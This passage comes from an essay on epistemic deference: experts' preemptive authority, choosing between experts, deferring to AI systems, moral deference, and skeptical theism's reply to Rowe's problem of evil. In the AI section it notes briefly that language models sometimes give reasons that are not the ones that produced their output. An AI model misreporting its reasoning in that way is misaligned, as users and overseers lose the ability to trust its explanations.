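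He proposes that an expert's judgment preempts only reasons from the expert's own field. The patient can still consider what other experts say, whether the claim contradicts itself, and what is known in other fields. Taking 4,000 pills an hour means swallowing more than one a second, so a patient needs no medical knowledge to see that it is impossible. If a doctor prescribes ten times the usual dose by mistake, the patient can compare the prescription with the leaflet in the box, which other experts wrote.

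Some claims that seem absurd will pass these tests, and Grundmann accepts this because some of them are true. For example, if someone added 12 meters to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and spaced it evenly above the ground, the gap would be about 1.9 meters, because the radius of a circle grows by the added length divided by 2π. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

He goes too far in concluding that a claim's absurdity never counts against it. Under a red lamp, white and red objects both look red, so a viewer can't tell them apart by color. But mistaken prescriptions look absurd more often than correct ones do. Suppose 1% of prescriptions contain an error, and half of those look absurd to the patient, compared with one in 1,000 correct prescriptions. An absurd-looking prescription then has about an 83% chance of being wrong. In modern physics, where true claims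 may look absurd as often as false ones, a listener could infer almost nothing from a claim's absurdity. The same reasoning applied to Deep Blue's strange moves.

Lackey raises another danger in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), which is that some experts prey on the people who rely on them. A doctor who abuses patients may tell them the abuse is a medical procedure. A patient's feeling that something is wrong may then be the best evidence available, and the doctor's accuracy at diagnosis is no reason to ignore it. The track-record argument is based on experts' competence and takes their goodwill for granted.

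### Whether authorities should give understanding

Christoph Jäger objects that preemption leaves out much of what people want from authorities. In an earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he called Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, who defended near-absolute political authority. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not just to replace their reasons with the teacher's answer. Socrates could help people understand a question even though he said he did not know the answer.

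Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a long flight when he was a trainee pilot. His plan included passing one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without saying why. Bocheński obeyed, which was probably the safer choice, but it left him no better at planning his next flight.

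Defenders of preemption can accept much of this. Zagzebski agrees that moral understanding, at least, cannot come from an authority's word alone, though other people can help someone reach it. Grundmann notes that preempted reasons do not disappear. A pupil can accept the teacher's answer and still check their own reasoning to find the mistake. Go players do something similar when they accept that KataGo's move is better and then try to work out why.

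Jäger therefore has a good objection to treating preemption as a learner's whole relationship with an authority, but not to believing the authority in the meantime. He also mentions the worry that people may be unable to stop a reason from affecting their belief while they keep it in mind and still think it a good one. Zagzebski agrees that psychologists need to study whether people can do this.

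Lackey would prefer people to treat experts as advisers whose opinions they weigh with the rest of their evidence, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who has not seen a patient's test results and tells him a diagnosis she heard from a colleague. The diagnosis may be correct, but the specialist could not explain it if he asked.

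Lackey thinks this also makes experts easier to choose, because novices can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind, even if they cannot tell who is more reliable. These are good qualities in an adviser but poor evidence of accuracy. Dr Fox's audiences, for example, thought he had organized his material well.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He compares this with a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. He considers five sources of evidence that a novice might use in a similar way. Some of them are much less useful when nobody can follow the expert's reasoning.

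| Source of evidence | What remains when nobody can follow the expert |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their replies to each other | Very little, because nobody can distinguish a good reply from a fluent one |
| Agreement from other experts | Agreement between agents that reached the same answer separately |
| Assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials | Assessments based on tests of the expert's results |
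| Evidence of interests and biases | Facts about who gains from the answer, but not whether bias affected the reasoning |
| Past track record | The full record, wherever people can check the results |

Track records are the best evidence for a novice because a person can check a prediction without understanding how it was made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. But many experts have no record on the kind of claim in question. An economist who makes 50-year forecasts, for example, may not live to see whether any of them were right.

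Agreement among experts counts for less when they have copied one another. Three chess engines from different developers all chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange, but their agreement would be weaker evidence for the move if the developers had shared their methods. The same applies to AI systems trained on the same data.

### Deferring to AI systems

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks how people should treat an AI system that is more reliable than they are in some field. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange makes a strong case for it. If the system is more accurate, any compromise with the user's opinion risks making the result worse. Some specialized systems also avoid human problems such as fatigue.

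Lange rejects this view because he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. Systems can shape what people read and believe without their noticing, which makes errors harder to recognize. A doctor who replaces their own reasons with an opaque system's output may get no new reasons in return. Many language models now offer reasons, but these are not always the ones that produced the output.

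He proposes that people treat an AI system's outputs as contributory reasons, which count alongside the user's own. In practice, users would defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
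- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but it is close to Grundmann's version of it, which also lets people use disagreement among experts and evidence the expert has not considered. When none of the four conditions applies, Lange tells the user to defer, without saying how the user's ordinary reasons should still contribute. The invented example of the expert and the novice suggests that the user should adopt the system's verdict but be less confident in it when their own independent judgment contradicts it.

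A supporter of AI preemptionism could argue that even four exceptions are too many, because people are bad at recognizing when one applies. The radiologists in Nikhil Agarwal's study, for example, trusted their own reading too much. People who feel sure they have noticed something new may often be wrong, and a strict rule would prevent those mistakes.

But a strict rule would also prevent people from correcting the system when they can see that it is wrong. A Go player who sees an opponent surrounding KataGo's ring of stones has good reason to override its recommended move, even though KataGo nearly always plays better than the player does. For yes-or-no questions, allowing exceptions improves accuracy if people are right more than half the time when they override the system. How often they are right can be measured, and will probably differ between experienced doctors and members of the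 public.

Lange also argues that weighing their own reasons keeps professionals skilled enough to notice when a system fails. That is a good reason for them to keep forming their own opinions, but they could do so and still adopt the system's answer every time. A doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the system's gets this practice even if she then adopts the system's diagnosis.

### Moral questions

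Many philosophers who accept deference about medicine or physics think deferring about right and wrong is worse. In a 2009 article, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realized that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Most people find this odder than asking a mechanic about a carburetor. It would also be less odd if Eleanor had asked a biologist whether fish feel pain and then decided for herself whether to eat them.

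One explanation is that people cannot easily tell who is good at moral judgment. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's argument that moral expertise cannot be checked independently, whereas a forecast of rain can. People who rate advisers by their own moral views will tend to choose those who share their mistakes. Suppose someone answers 70% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. To them, a perfect adviser would seem right only 70% of the time, while an adviser who made all the same mistakes would seem perfect.

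Zagzebski nonetheless thinks moral authority is justified in the same way as any other. A person may notice that they have often resisted a friend's advice and later saw that it was right. This is better evidence than immediate agreement, because the person did not share the friend's view at the time. But it depends on the person's later judgment being better than their earlier judgment. Lackey's example of people raised in a racist group applies here too, since they may accept more of its teachings as they get older.

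Hills gives a different explanation, which applies even if Eleanor knows that her friend is always right. She thinks people should aim for moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an action is wrong and to judge new cases. People also deserve more credit for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Few people care whether a driver understands why a carburetor needs repair, as long as the car works. But someone who keeps a promise only because a friend told them to seems to be missing something.

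This explains why moral deference seems second-best, but not why anyone should prefer to act on their own poor judgment. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, points out that people who worry that they are biased may make things worse by thinking further, because they get more chances to talk themselves into what they want. A manager deciding whether to promote a close friend may do better to accept a fair-minded colleague's decision. In Lackey's example, someone knows they are bad at recognizing sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. That person would usually do better to take the colleague's word, at least until they learn to recognize the remarks themselves.

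Eleanor might likewise be right to stop eating meat on her friend's word while she thinks about the question. But she cannot tell from her friend's answer whether it is also wrong to wear leather, eat eggs or feed meat to a cat. She will have to ask about each separately, or find out why her friend thinks eating meat is wrong.

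## When a wiser agent's decision looks wrong: the argument over God's reasons

A patient who hears a doctor recommend 4,000 pills an hour can conclude that the doctor has made a mistake. An agent who supposedly never makes mistakes is harder to judge when it seems to do something terrible. Judaism, Christianity and Islam traditionally describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, yet people and animals suffer horribly for no reason anyone can see.

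Some philosophers used to argue that God and evil could not both exist. As Perrine and Wykstra (2017) explain in *Skeptical Theism*, most now think this argument fails, because God might have a good reason to permit some evils, such as leaving people free to choose. Philosophers have since argued mostly about whether the evils we observe are evidence against God.

### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 William Rowe asked readers to imagine a fawn caught in a forest fire that lightning started. The fawn is badly burned and lies in agony for five days before it dies. Nobody's free choice caused its suffering, and the suffering does not improve the fawn's character.

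Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, calls an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or having to permit something just as bad. His argument is short:

1. There are probably pointless evils, such as the fawn's suffering.
2. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
3. Therefore, God probably does not exist.

Most people on both sides accept the second step, so the dispute is about the first. Nobody can think of a good that would require the fawn to suffer for five days instead of four, or instead of dying instantly. Even eternal life with God, the greatest good Rowe could think of, does not seem to depend on the fawn's suffering. Rowe concluded that because we see no good reason for it, there probably is none.

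### When failing to find a reason is evidence

Stephen Wykstra attended a seminar that Rowe taught in the summer of 1982 and stayed on for about two weeks to argue with him. In *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, Wykstra (1984) argued that failing to see something is a good reason to think it isn't there only if we would probably have noticed it if it were, and that inferences like Rowe's have to meet this condition.

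Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if you would expect to see it if it were. Someone who looks around a garage and sees no dog can conclude that there is no dog, but can't rule out fleas by looking, because a garage with fleas in it would look no different. Rowe accepted this condition, but he and Wykstra disagreed about whether God's reason for allowing the fawn's suffering, if there were one, would be easy to see, like the dog, or hard to see, like the fleas.

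Suppose someone at first thinks a thing is as likely to be there as not, and would notice it with probability n if it were there. If they look and find nothing, the probability that it is there is (1 − n) / (2 − n).

| What they look for | Chance of noticing it if it is there (invented) | Chance that it is there after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 95% | 5% |
| A flea | 1% | Just under 50% |
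| God's reason, if people could often see such reasons | 50% | 33% |
| God's reason, if people could seldom see them | 10% | 47% |

Failing to see a good reason for suffering always makes it at least slightly less likely that one exists, unless we had no hope of noticing it. Almeida and Oppy use this point in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* against Wykstra's original claim that suffering should not reduce our confidence in God "in the least". They imagine discovering a billion other inhabited planets in our galaxy, where trillions of intelligent beings live in constant misery. On Wykstra's view, even this would be no evidence against God. He withdrew the claim in 1996, and now needs to show only that the evidence is weak.

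Critics also found a problem with how he worded the condition. Suppose a day care center tells a parent that their child has slept at nap time every day for three months. The parent can reasonably believe that the child is asleep at nap time today. But if the child were awake, the earlier reports would be the same, so the condition seems to rule out this reasonable belief.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated it in terms of probability. Evidence strong enough to turn doubt into belief must be less than 50% likely if the belief is false. In the table, someone who starts out 50% confident that there is no reason can become at most 67% confident from evidence that fails this test.

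### The infant and its parents

Wykstra compared people to a one-month-old infant to argue that we would seldom notice God's reasons. He suggested that God's wisdom exceeds ours at least as much as an adult's exceeds the infant's. An infant having a painful treatment feels the pain but doesn't know what illness is, so its failure to see the point of the treatment is no evidence that there isn't one. Wiser parents also plan further ahead, and their child will understand even less of what they are doing.

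This view became known as skeptical theism. Its defenders argue that even if God exists, we should not expect to see God's reasons for permitting many evils, so our failure to see them is little or no evidence against God's existence.

Rowe agreed that God would know of goods beyond our understanding, but denied that those must be the goods for which God permits suffering. A grandmaster knows many strategies that a club player has never heard of, but may still capture a queen for the obvious reason. Rowe also thought that people who suffered for some good would usually recognize that good once it came about. Believers can reply that the good lies in the distant future or an afterlife, but he considered that an extra claim, which does not follow from God's existence alone.

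Adding such a claim can protect almost any theory from awkward evidence. Astronomers who believed that Mars circled the earth explained its apparent backward motion by adding smaller circles to its path. Still, an afterlife is a reasonable addition if God's existence would make it fairly likely, even if not certain, and a being who could see the whole of history might well make very long plans.

The comparison with an infant also fits the fawn badly because a sick child who has a painful treatment usually gets better, whereas the fawn dies. Perrine and Wykstra note that philosophers disagree about how a good has to be connected to the one who suffers for it. If the sufferer must benefit, a hidden reason for the fawn's death is much less likely unless fawns have an afterlife too.

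### Whether the goods we know are typical

Rowe later restated his inference as a generalization from experience: no good we know of justifies God in permitting this suffering, so probably no good does. People often reason this way. A gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper and never seen one flower in early spring can reasonably conclude that hot peppers don't flower then. But a gardener who has grown only habaneros has too narrow a sample to draw that conclusion about hot peppers in general.

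Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all the possible goods there are. He says the same about evils and about the ways in which obtaining a good can require permitting an evil. He allows that our sample may be representative but thinks we can't tell. Atheists can accept this argument, which does not depend on comparing God with a parent.

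His doubt about how goods depend on evils means that God's reason for permitting the fawn's suffering might be a good we already value. The suffering might be connected to that good in a way we know nothing about, just as a grandmaster's move may help to win in a way that a novice can't see.

Rowe admitted in 2006 that objections like this had "somewhat diminished" his confidence. He could not show that the goods we know of are a fair sample of all the goods there are.

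### Parents who comfort and explain

Rowe thought comparing God with a parent counted against God's existence. When a child is in the hospital, loving parents explain as much as they can, and if the child is too young to understand, they hold and comfort it. They don't go on vacation and leave everything to the nurses. But many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered terribly without any sense that God was with them. Rowe quotes Saint Anselm, who complained in the 11th century that he had never seen the God he was created to see.

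Skeptical theists reply that God's silence may also serve a good we can't see. Rowe conceded that he could not rule this out. But the reply is easier for Bergmann to make than for Wykstra. Wykstra compares God to a parent to argue that God's reasons would be hidden, so he can't simply ignore how parents behave when their reasons are hidden.

There are also many evils that nobody can explain. If people had a separate 10% chance of noticing God's reason for each one, failing 20 times would reduce the probability that God exists from 50% to about 11%. But Perrine and Wykstra object that evidence of the same kind does not keep adding up like this. Sunrise and sunset are evidence against the idea that the earth circles the sun with one side always facing it. Once we have rejected that idea, further sunrises are not evidence against the idea that the earth spins as it circles the sun.

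Suppose that God is equally likely to exist or not, and that if God exists, there is a 50% chance that God always explains or comforts and a 50% chance that God is often silent. The first clear case of unexplained, lonely suffering rules out a God who always explains or comforts, so the probability that God exists drops to 33% and stays there after later cases.

This is a good answer to the argument that simply adds up evils, but not to Rowe's point about parents. If loving parents are a good guide to what God would be like, a God who is often silent was unlikely from the start. If the chance of such silence was 10% instead of 50%, the same evidence would reduce the probability that God exists to about 9%. Both sides are therefore arguing about how likely God would be to stay silent, and neither has a good way to measure it.

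### If hidden reasons could justify anything

Almeida and Oppy ask readers to imagine witnessing a violent attack on a young child that they could easily stop at no risk to themselves. Anyone decent would intervene. They describe the reasoning behind this as follows:

1. I have a reason to stop the attack.
2. I have found no reason not to stop it.
3. So there is no reason not to stop it.
4. So, all things considered, I should stop it.

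The third step has the same form as Rowe's inference about the fawn. If we can't say that a hidden good is unlikely to justify God in allowing the attack, it is hard to see how we can say that one is unlikely to justify us in allowing it. Almeida and Oppy take it for granted that everyone should intervene, and conclude that a doubt strong enough to defeat Rowe's argument must be too strong. They are not accusing skeptical theists of standing by while children are hurt.

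One reply is that people have to act on the reasons they can see, because nobody knows all the consequences of their actions. Stopping the attack might have terrible effects a century later, but so might allowing it. If the unseen effects are equally likely to favor either choice, they cancel out in our expectations, and the harm to the child is reason enough to stop the attack.

That is a sensible way to decide what to do, but it creates a problem for the defense of God. If unseen effects are as likely to make things worse as better, they will outweigh the visible harm in fewer than half of cases, but if God is perfectly good, they must do so every time. If each of ten unrelated evils had a 40% chance of being justified, the chance that all ten were justified would be about one in 10,000.

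A skeptical theist can answer that the evils may be related, because one reason may justify God in permitting all of them. Peter van Inwagen suggests that any world with complex animals may have to either contain about as much suffering as ours or be massively irregular, with events constantly departing from natural laws. For all we know, he says, such irregularity would be at least as bad as the suffering. Bergmann could also refuse to assign any probability to unseen reasons. But then he could not assume that unseen effects cancel out for the bystander either, and Almeida and Oppy's objection would apply again.

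David Anderson offers a different reply, which depends on a distinction Wykstra drew in 1984. A mother may let her son neglect his homework and get a bad grade because she wants him to learn responsibility. The grade does no good, but leaving the choice to him does. God may likewise permit an attack so that people have a chance to prevent it, which would give the bystander every reason to step in. This reply could explain the attack on the child but not the case of the fawn, since nobody was there to save it.

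Believers may also say that God has told them to prevent harm. Bergmann and Michael Rea defended skeptical theism partly with this argument. According to Almeida and Oppy's *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, they also argued that skeptical theism "as such" does not undermine ordinary moral practice. This may be true of people who trust what God has told them, but they then need a reason for that trust.

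### Whether God might be lying

In *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, Wielenberg (2010) argues that skeptical theists may not have a good reason to trust what God tells us. They can't see any good reason for God to lie to us, but by their own argument, this doesn't show that there isn't one. Wielenberg says they must either accept doubts about everything God tells us or give up their answer to Rowe.

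Parents sometimes lie to children for the children's own good. Wielenberg cites the film *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father in a concentration camp persuades his young son that they are playing a game. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point to René Descartes in 1641, observing that people do not blame doctors who deceive patients for the sake of their health. Descartes replied that it would be contradictory for God to intend to deceive. Wielenberg finds this reply disappointing because Descartes asserted it without arguing for it.

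Some critics take the objection further and argue that if God might have a hidden reason to deceive us about anything, perhaps the earth is young and only looks old. Skeptical theists can reasonably answer that people can know things about the world by observing it, without first proving that God is not deceiving them. This answer works less well for a blissful afterlife, because many religious traditions say that people know about it only through God's revelation.

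Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson accept that God might have a reason to lie, but say that people can still expect God to tell the truth "other things being equal". Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013) quotes them as saying that skeptical theism forbids only judgments about what God would do all things considered. But other things being equal, God would also save the fawn from burning. If such a judgment is a good enough reason to believe God's promises, it should also count against God when the fawn isn't saved. If unseen reasons prevent it from counting against God, they also seem to prevent it from supporting belief in God's promises.

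The two cases differ in that everyone agrees that fawns have died in fires, but a believer can say that God has never lied. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) argues that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the skeptical theists' own, while *Sceptical theism and a lying God* defends him. The possibility of a good reason to lie does not mean that God often lies. Someone who expected one divine statement in a hundred to be false could still be 99% confident in each. But it is unclear where such a figure could come from if we can't judge how often God would have a good reason to lie.

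One possible source of trust in God's promises is his track record. In his later article *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg argues that the problem with trusting God's word comes less from skeptical theism than from the vast amount of unexplained evil, together with a record of divine deception about future events. His 2010 paper had cited the passage in Genesis where God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac and then stops him. Readers disagree about whether this was a deception, since God gave an order and did not say what would happen. Even a perfect record of keeping promises in this life would be limited evidence about the next one, because nobody alive can check whether God keeps his promises about it.

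Rowe points out that the same doubts affect believers who expect an afterlife because God is good, even if God never lies. For all we know, he says, God can redeem Satan and the other fallen angels only by denying eternal life to humans, and redeeming the angels might be the greater good.

### Evidence of goodness

Suppose that skeptical theism succeeds completely and the fawn's death is no evidence against God. Then the death shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chance that God exists, whether that estimate was 20% or 90%. Perrine and Wykstra stress that atheists can accept both of the view's main claims. Skeptical theism blocks an argument against God's goodness without giving any reason to believe in that goodness.

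The same doubts also make it harder to infer God's goodness from the good things that happen. If terrible suffering may serve a good we can't see, then a beautiful day or a recovery from illness may serve an evil we can't see. Bergmann's doubts cover evils as well as goods, and he adds that we may misjudge the total value of complicated events. Someone who accepts all this can't treat blessings as evidence of God's goodness while setting suffering aside because we can't judge it.

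A similar problem appears in the skeptical theists' answer to Paul Draper, who does not rely on Rowe's inference. Draper compares belief in God with the hypothesis that no supernatural person, kind or cruel, is responsible for the condition of living things. If that hypothesis is true, we should expect pleasure and pain to help animals survive and reproduce, whether or not they serve any moral purpose. If God exists, we might expect them to serve moral purposes too, such as rewarding the virtuous. Draper thinks the first prediction fits the facts much better.

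Skeptical theists reply that we don't know enough to say what pattern of pleasure and pain God would produce. Van Inwagen compares philosophers who think they do know with a sailor in Homer's time who judges by eye that a mountain is 30 miles away, and then that the sun is too. If van Inwagen is right, Draper can't use the pattern of pleasure and pain as evidence against God, but believers can't use it as evidence for God either.

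Believers therefore need evidence of God's goodness from elsewhere, such as a philosophical argument or what seems to be a direct experience of God. Rowe accepted that someone with strong enough evidence of this kind could reasonably conclude that an unknown good justifies the fawn's suffering. Almeida and Oppy also allow this inference. A club player reasons in a similar way when he trusts that a grandmaster has a good reason for a strange move.

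But the club player knows the grandmaster's aim and past results. We could not infer God's aims from God's wisdom alone, since a wise agent may not be a good one. Believers and atheists also disagree about which events count as God's past results. A believer may include answered prayers and kept promises, while Rowe would include the fawn's suffering.

Older children usually have better evidence about their parents than Wykstra's month-old infant does. A six-year-old who doesn't understand why she needs an injection can remember years of meals, comfort and kept promises, and can reasonably trust that her parents have a good reason this time too. The infant has very little experience of this kind. Its ignorance explains why it can't see the reason for a painful treatment, but gives it no grounds for thinking that its parents have a good one.
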